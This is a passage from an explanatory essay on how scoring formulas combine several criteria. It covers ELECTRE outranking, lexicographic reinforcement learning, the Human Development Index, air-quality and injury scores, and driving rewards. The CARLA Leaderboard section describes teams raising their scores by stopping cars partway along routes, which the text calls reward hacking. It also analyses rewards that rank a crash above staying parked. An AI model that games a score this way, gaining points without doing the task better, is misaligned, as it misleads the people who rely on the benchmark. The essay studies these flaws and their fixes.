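- It swaps to (69, 59, 49), which is better on speed and cost.

Every swap counted as an improvement, but the final vehicle is worse than the first on all three criteria. No gap exceeded 21 points, so the veto never applied.

The optimizer can also get round the veto. It cannot swap b, with a safety score of 60, directly for a, with a score of 10. But c outranks b and a outranks c, since the safety gap is only 25 each time, so it can reach a in two swaps. This can happen without a cycle, because the veto applies to each swap and not to the total loss of safety.

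ELECTRE instead compares all the options and then looks for a *kernel*, a set in which no option outranks another and at least one member outranks each option outside the set. For a, b and c, the kernel is a and b, so the method drops c and leaves the decision-maker with the original choice between a and b, including the unsafe vehicle. When options form a cycle, ELECTRE I treats them all as equally good, a step that Figueira and colleagues concede is open to criticism.

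No cleverer voting rule removes the problem cheaply. In *On some properties of outranking relations based on a concordance-discordance principle*, Bouyssou considers preferences that depend only on the lists of criteria. He assumes that each criterion has several distinct levels, that all their combinations are available, and that an option better on every criterion always wins. What follows depends on how orderly the designer wants the preference to be:

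- If it must be a complete ranking, possibly with ties, one criterion always overrides the others.
- If it must only be transitive (whenever x beats y and y beats z, x beats z), a fixed group of criteria wins whenever its members agree, and any member can prevent a result against it.
- If it must only be free of cycles, and gaining further criteria never hurts an option, some single criterion can still prevent every result against it.

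The last case requires as many levels on each criterion as there are criteria. These results are closely related to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining voters' rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Bouyssou calls the resulting distribution of power "somewhat unappealing", and it is unappealing for choosing a metro station. A designer who wants safety to prevail might accept it, provided that safety is the criterion with the power.

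Another solution is to compare every option with a fixed standard instead of with its rivals, as ELECTRE TRI does to sort options into categories. Suppose the standard for "acceptable" is (60, 60, 60), with the same weights and threshold and a plain veto on any shortfall of more than 40 points. Vehicle c is acceptable and a is not, and no vehicle with a safety score below 20 can qualify. A chain of small steps cannot lead past that limit, because the standard does not move. The veto now works as a gate and has the same weakness at its edge, since vehicles with safety scores of 20 and 19 can get opposite verdicts.

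### Why priorities have no formula

Fishburn proved that a non-compensatory preference that forms a complete ranking must be lexicographic if each criterion has at least three distinct levels. To see why with two criteria, suppose that neither has priority, so that two options tie whenever each leads on one criterion. Then (2, 3) ties with (3, 1), and (3, 1) ties with (1, 2). In a ranking, (2, 3) must then tie with (1, 2), but it is better on both criteria, so it must rank higher. One criterion must therefore decide every disagreement, and the other matters only when the options tie on the first.

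Designers cannot represent lexicographic order with a single score when safety varies continuously, because each safety level would need its own interval of scores and there are too few rational numbers to put a different one in each interval. Gérard Debreu gave the standard proof in 1954. It needs only two speeds, since the scores of a slow and a fast option mark the ends of each interval, so the obstacle lies entirely in the fineness of the safety scale. With finitely many outcomes, a large enough weight on safety always works. Let s be safety, v be speed, and δ be the smallest difference between two unequal safety scores. The score M × s + v ranks options lexicographically when M is greater than the full range of speed divided by δ. If designers record safety to two decimal places and speed runs from 0 to 1, any weight above 100 is enough. With six decimal places, the weight must exceed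 a million. As with the penalties for unsafe behaviour in temporal logic, no fixed weight is enough once the differences can be arbitrarily small.

A designer who only wants a minimum level of safety can avoid this by setting the score to s if safety s is below the required level t, and to t + v otherwise, where v is speed. Every failing option then scores below every passing one, failing options rank by safety alone, and passing options rank by speed alone. Unlike a gate that scores all failures zero, this formula gives a near miss a higher score than a disaster. It is one form of *thresholded* lexicographic order, in which safety has priority only up to the required level.

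### When tiny risks decide everything

Critics of strict priority object that it makes the smallest difference in risk decisive. Suppose a robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of injuring someone today if it stays in its depot, and a two-in-a-billion chance if it goes out with medicines. If safety comes first, the robot stays in the depot, however many people need the medicines. Exact ties are also rare when designers measure safety finely, so the lower priorities hardly ever matter.

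Strict priority can also let measurement error decide the choice. If engineers estimate a failure rate of about 1% from 1,000 test runs, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. A lexicographic comparison of two such estimates will often favor the policy that was luckier in testing, even if the other is much faster.

A designer who ranks safety above speed usually sets a tolerance, a margin within which two safety levels count as equal. Yutaka Nakamura's *Lexicographic additivity for multi-attribute preferences on finite sets* (1997) studies preferences of this kind, in which people make trade-offs between options that are close enough on the dominant criteria and otherwise let those criteria decide. A tolerance allows some safety to be exchanged for speed but limits the amount in any one comparison. When it is applied pair by pair, small concessions can add up to a large one, as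 they can with the veto.

### Learning with priorities

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, normally requires the reward to be a single number. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues instead keep a separate reward for each priority. The system should find the policies with the highest expected total of the most important reward, then choose among those by the next reward, and so on.

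One of their algorithms estimates, for every action and every reward, how much of that reward the system can expect after taking the action. In each situation it then filters the actions:

1. Keep the actions whose safety estimate is within a tolerance τ of the best.
2. Among these, keep the actions whose speed estimate is within τ of the best.
3. Continue through the remaining rewards and choose at random among the actions left.

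Suppose that three actions have (safety, speed) estimates of (0.90, 0.2), (0.89, 0.8) and (0.70, 1.0). With τ = 0.02, the first two pass the safety filter and the system takes the second. With τ = 0.005, it takes the first. The algorithm measures the tolerance from the highest safety estimate, so small concessions cannot add up within one decision. But adding an action that the system does not take can change its choice. If a fourth action with estimates of (0.915, 0) becomes available when τ = 0.02, the second action no longer passes the filter and the system takes the first.

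Skalse and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under standard conditions if τ is also smaller than any gap between the true values of two actions. They call this extra condition quite strong, because a designer generally cannot know the gaps in advance. It presumably applies only to values that differ, since read literally it also rules out ties, and without ties the lower priorities would never have any effect.

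For larger tolerances they prove a weaker guarantee. The policy's expected total of the top reward falls short of the optimum by at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This bound is larger than τ because the system can give up a little of the top reward at every step. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the bound is 1. If the top reward is the probability of finishing without an accident, that guarantees nothing, since a probability can't fall by more than 1. Guaranteeing a loss of at most one percentage point would require a tolerance of 0.0001.

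Their other family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly. It first improves the top reward, then improves the next one while keeping the top reward within a shrinking tolerance of the level already reached. At each step the algorithm follows a weighted sum of the rewards, but it changes the weights as it learns. If the top reward falls below the allowed level, its weight grows until the reward recovers. Changing the weights lets the algorithm approximate a priority that no fixed weights can express.

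Skalse and colleagues distinguish the lexicographic method from learning under a constraint, where the designer sets a limit on expected harm and the system maximizes performance within it. Setting the limit requires the designer to know what level of safety is possible. If the limit is too strict, no policy meets it, and if it is too loose, the system may use up whatever risk it allows. The lexicographic method doesn't require this knowledge, but it will sacrifice any amount of performance for a safety gain larger than the tolerance. It also doesn't guarantee safety during training, when the system still has to try unsafe actions to learn that they are unsafe.

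Later work, including *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), still uses the thresholded form. A threshold on risk avoids the problem of the parked robot, but the designer also has to decide what period it covers. A robot right at a limit of one accident in a thousand trips may look safe on each trip, but its chance of at least one accident over a thousand trips is about 63%.

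## Public indices: human development, air quality and injury severity

Governments, hospitals and international bodies also combine several scores into one. Many publish the formula, so outsiders can calculate the trade-off rates it implies and object to them. One well-documented dispute concerns the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has used to compare countries since 1990.

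### From one mean to another

The HDI covers health, education and income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set out the current calculation. Each measurement becomes a value between 0 and 1 according to its position between a fixed minimum and maximum:

value = (actual − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The limits are 20 and 85 years for life expectancy, and $100 and $75,000 for yearly income per person. UNDP uses the logarithms of a country's income and of both income limits because it assumes that each extra dollar does less for people than the one before. The education value is the average of a value for the schooling children can expect and a value for the schooling adults have had.

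In 2010 UNDP changed the way it combines the three values:

- before: HDI = (health + education + income) / 3
- since: HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

A country with values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 scores 0.70 under the arithmetic mean and about 0.62 under the geometric mean. In UNDP's present categories, 0.70 is the lowest score that counts as "high human development", so the new geometric formula moves the country down to "medium". Benin, UNDP's worked example, had values of 0.628, 0.396 and 0.550 in 2023, which give an HDI of 0.515. The arithmetic mean would give 0.525. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) puts the rise in the global HDI in 2025 at 0.001, a tenth of that difference.

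The geometric mean makes compensation harder but still allows it. At (0.9, 0.9, 0.3), offsetting a loss of 0.01 on the lowest value now takes a gain of about 0.03 on one of the others, instead of 0.01. Under the old formula, a country with two perfect values could reach "high" with only 0.10 on the third. It now needs at least 0.343, which is still a very low level of health or education.

The income maximum also limits compensation, since income above $75,000 adds nothing to the score. Nine countries were above that level in 2023.

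Within education, UNDP still uses the arithmetic mean, so children's expected schooling can fully offset adults' lack of schooling. UNDP justifies this in its technical notes by saying that many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to get all their children into school. Benin scores 0.578 for children and 0.213 for adults. If UNDP also used a geometric mean within education, Benin's HDI would be 0.495.

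### The price of a year of life

Martin Ravallion, who directed the World Bank's research group, objected to the new trade-off rates. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), he argued that the change had greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that the index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

His measure is the extra income per person that makes up for losing one year of life expectancy. For a country with income Y and today's limits, the arithmetic mean implies a price of

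Y × ln(75,000/100) / 65.

The geometric mean multiplies this price by the ratio of the country's income value to its health value. For Benin, where income was $3,806, the price falls from about $388 to about $340. The switch lowers the price wherever the income value is below the health value, which Ravallion found was true of all but eight of the 169 countries in the 2010 index.

When income is close to the minimum, the income value is close to zero, and so is the price of a year of life. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) reports a price of $0.51 for Zimbabwe, $5.51 for Liberia and about $9,000 for the richest countries. A policy that shortened lives by a year but added $0.52 to yearly income per person would therefore raise Zimbabwe's HDI. The price in the richest country was over 17,000 times the price in the poorest, although income was only 460 times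 higher.

Zimbabwe's HDI was 0.14, and the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had 0.24. Zimbabwe could have closed the gap by raising a single component score about fivefold. Ravallion calculated in *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world’s worst Human Development Index?* that this would have required raising life expectancy from 47 to 154 years or schooling from 8.2 to 41 years. An income of $240 a year, about halfway between the two countries' incomes, would also have been enough.

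Ravallion partly blamed the index's minimum income, which he thought was too high and which was just below Zimbabwe's income. With the minimum now at $100, an extra year of life expectancy is worth about $3.90 in the index for a country with an income of $180 and a life expectancy of 47. That is several times Zimbabwe's figure, but still only about 2% of yearly income.

### UNDP's reply

UNDP wanted the lowest value to count for more, and in Zimbabwe the lowest value was income. Rodríguez, then head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, defended the principle in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic should emphasize health more than it did before, and that the arithmetic mean does not allow this.

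He also rejected Ravallion's reading of the rates as the value of longevity. He wrote that the HDI measures capabilities, or people's opportunities to lead lives they find meaningful, and not how well off they are. Income adds a lot to those opportunities in poor countries and almost nothing in rich ones, which is why the rates differ so much. He did not think the change had distorted the picture of Africa either, since sub-Saharan Africa's HDI was 62.3% of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

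Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodríguez could not both dismiss trade-offs and praise the new formula for limiting substitution, because trade-offs and substitution are the same thing. He added that the weight on longevity itself had fallen in poor countries, so the treatment of income could not be the whole explanation.

Each argument is partly right. Under the geometric mean, the weight on a year of life is the old weight times the ratio of the country's HDI to its health value. An epidemic lowers the health value proportionally more than the HDI, so the weight rises, as Rodríguez wanted. But in a country whose health value is above its HDI, the weight is lower than the old one. One more year of life added 0.0017 to Zimbabwe's index, about a third of the 0.005 that an arithmetic mean with today's limits would add for every country.

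Ravallion preferred an index that Satya Chakravarty had proposed in 2003, which raises each value to a power between 0 and 1 and then averages the results. It ranks countries in the same order as a power mean with that exponent, so its trade-off rates lie between those of the arithmetic and geometric means. The drawback appears when a value is near zero. With a power of one half, a country with values of (1, 1, 0) ranks above one with 0.4 on all three, whereas the geometric mean gives the first country a score of zero. In *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, Zambrano (2017) similarly found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs but the HDI gives more sensible rankings.

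When UNDP adjusts the HDI for inequality within a country, it multiplies each dimension's value by the ratio of the geometric to the arithmetic mean across people. One person without schooling would make the geometric mean zero, so UNDP adds a year to everyone's schooling. For two people with 0 and 8 years, the geometric mean becomes 3 and the arithmetic mean 5, so the education value falls by 40% instead of 100%. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on a number that UNDP chose to make the formula work.

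### Reporting the worst pollutant

In *Evaluation and Decision Models*, Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues discuss compensation in the HDI and non-compensation in an air quality index. The US Air Quality Index, for example, converts the concentration of each pollutant to a common scale on which higher is worse, and reports the highest result. This is the same rule as taking the minimum on a scale where higher is better. Values up to 100 are generally acceptable, and values above 150 are unhealthy for everyone. The table shows three invented days.

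| Day | Ozone | Fine particles | Nitrogen dioxide | Worst pollutant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 110 | 105 | 100 | 110 | 105 |
| Tuesday | 112 | 30 | 20 | 112 | 54 |
| Wednesday | 170 | 20 | 20 | 170 | 70 |

An agency would want this rule because of days like Wednesday. If it reported an average of 70, people would think the air was fine, although the ozone alone was enough to harm them. Low levels of other pollutants do not protect anyone's lungs from ozone.

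Because the index reports only the highest pollutant score, it ranks Tuesday as slightly worse than Monday, although on Monday people breathed three pollutants at or near the limit. Halving Monday's particles would have left the index at 110. A mayor judged by the index therefore has a reason to work only on ozone. Temporal logic has the same problem, known there as shadowing. Agencies can recover some of the lost information by naming the pollutant that set the value or publishing the separate figures. Canada's Air Quality Health Index instead adds up the estimated health risks of several pollutants, so a reduction in any of them improves the score.

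### Adding squares for injuries

Hospitals use the Injury Severity Score to describe patients with several injuries. A doctor grades the worst injury in each of six body regions from 0 (none) to 5 (critical), then squares the three highest grades and adds the squares. Grades of (5, 4, 3) give 25 + 16 + 9 = 50, and (4, 4, 4) give 48. A plain sum would give 12 for both. Squaring gives more weight to the worst injury, so the method falls between adding the grades and counting only the worst injury.

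Susan Baker and colleagues introduced the score in 1974, using data on 2,128 people injured in motor vehicles in Baltimore. They rejected the plain sum because patients with grades 4 and 3 died at a different rate from patients with grades 5 and 2. They chose squares as "the simplest nonlinear function".

Dehouche (2021), in *On Some Statistical and Axiomatic Properties of the Injury Severity Score*, calls the resulting compensation arbitrary. In his example, a procedure improves a patient's third injury by two grades, but waiting for it makes the second injury one grade worse. One patient goes from (5, 4, 3) to (5, 5, 1), and the score rises from 50 to 51. Another goes from (4, 4, 4) to (5, 4, 2), and the score falls from 48 to 45. The same change counts as harm to the first patient and as a benefit to the second because going from grade 4 to 5 adds 9 points, whereas going from 3 to 1 removes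 8 and going from 4 to 2 removes 12.

Dehouche objects that the compensation rate is not fixed, as it would be in a weighted sum. A varying rate is not a fault in itself, because a third injury may well be more dangerous to someone who already has two bad ones. His criticism is stronger when directed at the choice of squares. Other powers give different answers to the same question:

| Rule | (5, 4, 3) → (5, 5, 1) | (4, 4, 4) → (5, 4, 2) |
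|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 → 11, better | 12 → 11, better |
| Sum of squares | 50 → 51, worse | 48 → 45, better |
| Sum of cubes | 216 → 251, worse | 192 → 197, worse |

Simplicity is no reason to prefer squares to cubes. The order of two patients can also flip when both improve in the same way. Dehouche starts with (4, 4, 0) and (5, 2, 2), which score 32 and 33. After each patient's worst injury improves by one grade, the scores are 25 and 24. After the injury that is now second-worst improves by one grade, they are 20 and 21. A hospital that treated the patient with the higher score first would have switched priority twice.

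Unlike UNDP, hospitals have an outcome, patient survival, against which to check their formula. In the Baltimore data, 43% of patients with grades (4, 3, 3) died, compared with 59% of those with grades 5 and 3 and a third injury of at most 2, although (4, 3, 3) and (5, 3, 0) both score 34. The score can also put patients in the wrong order. Among those with (5, 3, 3), who score 43, 86% died, compared with 62% of those with grades 5 and 4 and a third injury of at most 2, who can score up to 45. Some of these groups were small, so chance may explain part of the difference.

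Dehouche reports that cubes fit mortality better than squares. Both have a correlation of 0.92 with mortality, but cubes have higher mutual information with it (0.71 against 0.55), a measure of how much can be learned about one quantity from another. This is weak support for cubes, because mutual information ignores order. A formula that gave every combination of injuries its own number would score well even if it ranked the patients backwards. Cubes also put (5, 3, 3) below (5, 4, 2), as squares do.

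Dehouche treats cubes as another arbitrary formula. He recommends that each emergency department choose its own formula by simulating the injuries it usually sees and optimizing the outcome it cares about. Departments could then no longer compare their scores directly, which matters for research but less for deciding whom to treat first.

### A stricter average for general intelligence

Like UNDP, researchers who try to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) have no separate outcome to check a formula against. A 2025 definition of AGI by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scores ten cognitive abilities and takes the arithmetic mean of the scores. Fourati objects that a model can then look general while completely lacking an essential ability.

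His replacement averages the power means for all exponents from −1 (the harmonic mean) to 1 (the arithmetic mean). This lowers the score of the 2023 language model GPT-4 from 27% to 7% and that of GPT-5 from 58% to 24%.

The combined measure still lets high scores make up for low ones, since half of the exponents it covers are above zero. A model with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would get about 38%, with the tiny positive value that Fourati substitutes for zeros. A model with 35% on all ten would get 35% and rank lower.

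When a component score is near zero, Fourati's measure is as steep as the HDI was for Zimbabwe. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% instead of zero on long-term memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. The arithmetic mean rises by 3 points, to 61%, while Fourati's measure more than doubles, from 24% to about 55%. Researchers who wanted to raise the measure would do best to work on memory first. That may be good advice, but the size of the gain comes from the formula, not from evidence about how much memory matters.

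Fourati supports the measure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, both closer to the measure's 24% for the model than to 58%. But percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, and the 24% depends on the range of exponents. Averaging over exponents from 0 to 1 would have given about 46%.

Each of the ten scores is an arithmetic mean of narrower skills, much like UNDP's education value. GPT-5 gets 70% for on-the-spot reasoning even though it scored zero on adapting to new rules. Switching to a weighted geometric mean of the same skills lowers that score to 19%, and lowers its auditory processing score from about 60% to almost zero. Fourati therefore considers even the 24% optimistic. But if he used the geometric mean at both levels, a few missing skills would keep the total close to zero, and progress on the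 other skills would barely raise it.

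## Automated driving: summed rewards and a multiplied score

Governments publish their indices for people to read, but in automated driving, combined scores are used as targets to optimize. A learning algorithm may change how the car drives to raise its score, or a competing team may change its software to climb a ranking. The two main requirements are to reach the destination and to avoid hitting anyone. Researchers who train cars by reinforcement learning have mostly added the scores for these requirements, while the best-known competition in simulated driving multiplies them.

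### Seven rewards that rank a crash above a parked car

The reward for an automated car is usually a weighted sum of terms for speed, progress, lane position and collisions. The car receives this reward at every time step, often ten times a second, and the rewards are added up over the trip. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked whether these totals rank trips sensibly. They collected 19 papers, including every one they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward and the rules for ending a trip, so they wrote to the other papers' authors for the missing details.

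For each reward they estimated the total for three trips:

- *success*: the car reaches its destination
- *parked*: the car never moves
- *crash*: the car drives well for half the route and then collides

Hardly anyone would prefer a certain crash to staying parked. Collisions appear to be impossible in one of the ten papers. Of the rewards in the other nine, seven gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. The table shows five of these nine rewards, starting with the three that failed.

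| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in the CARLA simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway driving (2019) | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

In the roundabout task, a car driving at the speed with the highest reward, 5 metres per second, gains 5 points every tenth of a second and loses 0.1 for the time taken. It loses 10 points for a collision and 1 more if it leaves the lane in the process. At that speed, it regains those 11 points in less than a quarter of a second.

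In the 2017 CARLA reward, each metre of progress earns one point, and each unit of damage subtracts 0.00002 points. Knox and colleagues measure damage on a scale from 0 to 1, so wrecking the car cancels out 0.02 millimetres of progress. The result does not depend on that scale, since a drive that earned 500 points before crashing would score below staying parked only if the damage exceeded 25 million units.

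A collision ends the trip, so the car also loses the points it would have earned on the rest of the route. On the roundabout, that loss is 612.5 points at the halfway mark and almost nothing just before the exit. The car therefore has a reason to avoid a crash when it can, but no reason to stay parked when driving is too dangerous, because even a crash in the first second scores higher than sitting still until time runs out, which loses 50 points.

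One of the seven matters less because it comes from a racing video game. Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge it by real-world safety standards.

### How many successful trips pay for one crash

The intersection and crowd rewards put the three trips in the right order, but they could still accept too many crashes. Knox and colleagues measured this with an *indifference point*. Suppose that a car succeeds with probability p and crashes halfway otherwise. The indifference point is the value of p at which the car's expected total equals the total for staying parked. Rearranging the equation gives the number of successful trips that pay for one crash:

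p/(1 − p) = (parked − crash) / (success − parked)

For the intersection this is 9.1/1.8, or about 5. A car that crashes once in every six attempts does about as well as one that stays parked, and a slightly better driver scores higher than the parked car. For the crowd it is about 25. (Knox and colleagues print a total of −516 for the crash in the crowd, which leaves out the part of the penalty that grows with speed. Their final figures match the full penalty, which gives the −2,342 in the table.)

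To compare these rewards with human drivers, the paper converts the ratio into kilometres per collision. The distance per collision includes the successful trips needed to offset the crash and the half trip before the impact. This gives 0.11 kilometres per collision for the intersection route, which is about 20 metres long, and 1.02 for the crowd route, which is about 40.

They based the human crash rate on police-reported crashes of American drivers, and estimated a rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by multiplying the risk of sober drivers that age by 37. A car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers would pass under the stricter of the two rewards. That ratio implies about 2,000 kilometres between crashes for the drunk teenagers and about 75,000 for the sober ones.

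The comparison makes the rewards look a little worse than they are, because the human figures average over every kind of road, and anyone would crash more often per kilometre in a crowd or at an intersection. But this is unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000, and one crash in 26 trips through a crowd is too many even without the comparison.

The accepted distances also depend on the time limit used in training. In the crowd task, the parked car gets −120 because Knox and colleagues assume that the trip ends after two minutes. With a four-minute limit it would get −240, and the accepted distance per collision would fall from 1.02 to 0.42 kilometres. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers mostly set time limits to keep training feasible, yet the choice can more than double the accepted crash rate.

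Raising the collision penalty would fix the ratio, but the penalty would have to be very large, as it would for an averaged specification when accidents are rare. For the intersection reward to require 2,000 kilometres per crash, or about 100,000 successful crossings, the penalty would have to be about 180,000 points instead of 10.

### Why the penalties are so small

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties mild: a car that has just started to learn crashes constantly, and with a heavy penalty it may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. In their view, the reward defines the task, so it shouldn't depend on how well the car currently drives.

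Eight groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms or weights of a sum by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Weights found this way depend on what helped one algorithm learn in one simulator, so they do not show how many trips anyone thinks would make up for a crash.

Many rewards also include terms for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane. Knox and colleagues found such terms in 13 of the 19 papers. In one, the car collects about 7.5 points per second while no other vehicle is near, and a collision subtracts 50, so seven seconds on an empty road make up for a crash.

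Knox and colleagues accept some trade-offs. Fuel costs and collisions both matter, and a correctly weighted sum would let fuel savings influence the driving without noticeably raising the number of collisions. But keeping to the middle of the lane is only a proxy for good driving, so a car can earn more reward for it while driving worse overall, for example by refusing to move over for a pedestrian.

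They suggest finding the weights by expressing every term in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so a one-in-a-million risk of death costs $11.60. The total is still a sum, so a saving of $12 elsewhere would outweigh that risk. But the trade-off rate is explicit, so anyone can challenge it.

Knox and colleagues point out that a sum may also be the wrong form if success means reaching the destination without a collision. Progress itself is hard to measure. A car that always stops halfway has the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second. The CARLA competition multiplies the scores for its requirements, which is closer to "and", but it gives the same kind of partial credit for distance.

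### The CARLA driving score

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator, and its Leaderboard ranks driving systems on routes through simulated towns. The driving score for a route is

R × P

where R is the percentage of the route that the car completes and P is a penalty factor. P starts at 1. Under the rules in the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplied it by a number below 1:

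- 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian
- 0.60 for hitting another vehicle
- 0.65 for hitting a static object
- 0.70 for running a red light or failing to yield to an emergency vehicle
- 0.80 for running a stop sign

A car that completed the route and hit one pedestrian scored 50, as did a car that stopped halfway with no infractions. P could never reach zero, so no number of collisions erased the credit for distance. The ranking uses the arithmetic mean over all routes, so a good route can also make up for a bad one.

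The driving score fails Knox and colleagues' ordering test too. A parked car scores 0, while a car that drives half the route, hits a pedestrian and stops scores 25. This ordering is defensible in a competition, where a car that never moves should come last, but the score would be a poor reward for training a car that can choose whether to set off.

### When stopping early wins

Suppose that infractions reduce P by a constant factor I for every kilometre driven. On a route of L kilometres, a car that drives a fraction x of the route scores

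S(x) = 100 × x × I^(Lx).

The derivative is 100 × I^(Lx) × (1 + xL ln I). Since I is below 1, its logarithm is negative, and the derivative is zero at

x = −1/(L ln I).

With I = 0.8 and L = 10, the score peaks at x = 0.45. Stopping there gives a score of 16.5, compared with 10.7 for finishing the route.

The score peaks because each further kilometre adds the same amount to R but removes a fixed share of everything the car has collected so far. The best distance is −1/ln I kilometres. For I = 0.8, that is 4.5 kilometres, whether the route is 10 or 100 kilometres long. At the best distance, P is always 1/e, or about 0.37.

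Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) found this incentive while preparing an entry for the competition. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, they report that stopping early raises the score when I is below 0.907. The formula gives this threshold because the score peaks before the end of the route when I is below e^(−1/L), and they used a route length of 10.295 kilometres. For the 10-kilometre route above, the threshold is 0.905, and 0.8 is well below it. At I = 0.95, the formula puts the peak at x = 1.95, beyond the end of the route, so the car scores highest by finishing.

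Hitting two vehicles reduces P to 0.36, which is below the threshold, so a car that would hit about two vehicles per route scores higher by stopping early.

Zimmerlin and colleagues' system, a version of TransFuser++, learns to drive by imitating a rule-based expert. They estimated its I at 0.43, which makes the best stopping point 1.18 kilometres, or 11.5% of the route. They made the car stop after 1 to 1.5 kilometres. The table shows their results on CARLA's 20 official validation routes, once with training data from every town and once with the validation town left out.

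| Training data | Stops early | R | P | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All towns | no | 68.53 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| All towns | yes | 11.47 | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Validation town left out | no | 50.20 | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Validation town left out | yes | 10.91 | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Stopping early multiplied the score by 5.3 in one case and 3.5 in the other, although the car drove no better. The measured values of P, 0.43 and 0.34, are close to the 0.37 the formula predicts at the best stopping point.

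In the formula, infractions accumulate at a steady rate. Real collisions happen at random, which makes the best distance a little longer. If the car hits one vehicle per kilometre on average, the expected value of P after d kilometres is e^(−0.4d), and the best distance is 2.5 kilometres instead of 2.0.

On the competition's secret test routes, no good entry had completed more than 18.1% of the distance. Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all of these teams were using early stopping, knowingly or not. Low completion alone is weak evidence of early stopping, because cars also get stuck, and the Leaderboard ends a route when a car does nothing for 180 seconds.

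The organizers of the CARLA Leaderboard reached the same conclusion, however. When they released version 2.1 in March 2025, they explained that participants had worked out that the best way to get a high score was to stop partway through a route. Teams were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their cars. This was reward hacking by people, since the learning algorithm had no part in choosing when to stop.

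### Two ways to remove the incentive

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a normalized driving score, which replaces P with I, the penalty per kilometre. For a car with a steady infraction rate, the new score, 100 × x × I, rises linearly with distance, so the car always scores highest by finishing the route. To keep scores in a similar range to the old ones, they also cut every penalty factor to a fifth of its value, for example from 0.5 to 0.1 for hitting a pedestrian.

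The organizers chose a different formula, which the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets out:

P = 1 / (1 + A)

A is the sum of the coefficients for every infraction the car commits. The coefficients are 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for another vehicle, 0.60 for a static object, 0.40 for running a red light or failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, and 0.25 for running a stop sign. Getting stuck for four minutes in one of the staged traffic situations adds 0.4, and driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic adds up to 0.4. Distance driven off the road does not count toward the score.

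To see that early stopping no longer pays, suppose that infractions come at a steady rate, so that A = kx for some positive constant k. The score is then

S(x) = 100x / (1 + kx),

and its derivative is 100/(1 + kx)². This is always positive, so every further stretch of road raises the score, however badly the car drives. When the car doubles its distance, kx doubles, but 1 + kx less than doubles. The result also holds for averages when collisions come at random. If the car would hit m pedestrians on average over the full route, its expected score is 100 × (1 − e^(−mx))/m, which also rises with x.

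If all the infractions of the earlier car with I = 0.8 are vehicle collisions, it has about 4.4 of them over 10 kilometres. Under the new rule, it scores 24.6 if it finishes the route and 18.9 if it stops at 45%.

The proof depends on the steady rate. A car that has a clean record after 90% of the route but is certain to hit a pedestrian in the last 10% scores 90 if it stops and 50 if it goes on. This result is sensible, because the car should stop. In general, going on raises the score only if the distance grows by a larger proportion than 1 + A does.

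The first pedestrian collision still halves the score, but later ones reduce it less. The table compares the three formulas for a 10-kilometre route.

| Outcome | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the route, no infractions | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Whole route, one pedestrian hit | 50 | 50 | 79 |
| Whole route, three pedestrians hit | 12.5 | 25 | 50 |
| Whole route, ten pedestrians hit | 0.1 | 9.1 | 10 |

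Both replacements removed the gain from quitting by reducing how much collisions lower the score. The normalized score spreads each collision over the distance driven, so a single collision on a long route lowers it only slightly. Under version 2.1, the next collision takes away a smaller share of the score as the car's record gets worse. A car with a clean record must double its distance to make up for hitting a pedestrian, but a car that has already hit one vehicle needs only 59% more.

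As a result, a car can score higher by hitting a pedestrian and continuing than by stopping. Suppose a car has hit one vehicle and is halfway along the route. It scores 29 if it stops there and 37 if it goes on, hits a pedestrian and finishes the route. Under version 2.0, it would have scored 30 either way.

### NAVSIM: gates times a weighted average

NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recordings of real traffic, uses gates for the most serious failures. A system plans a path for the next few seconds, and the benchmark scores the plan as

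C × D × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12.

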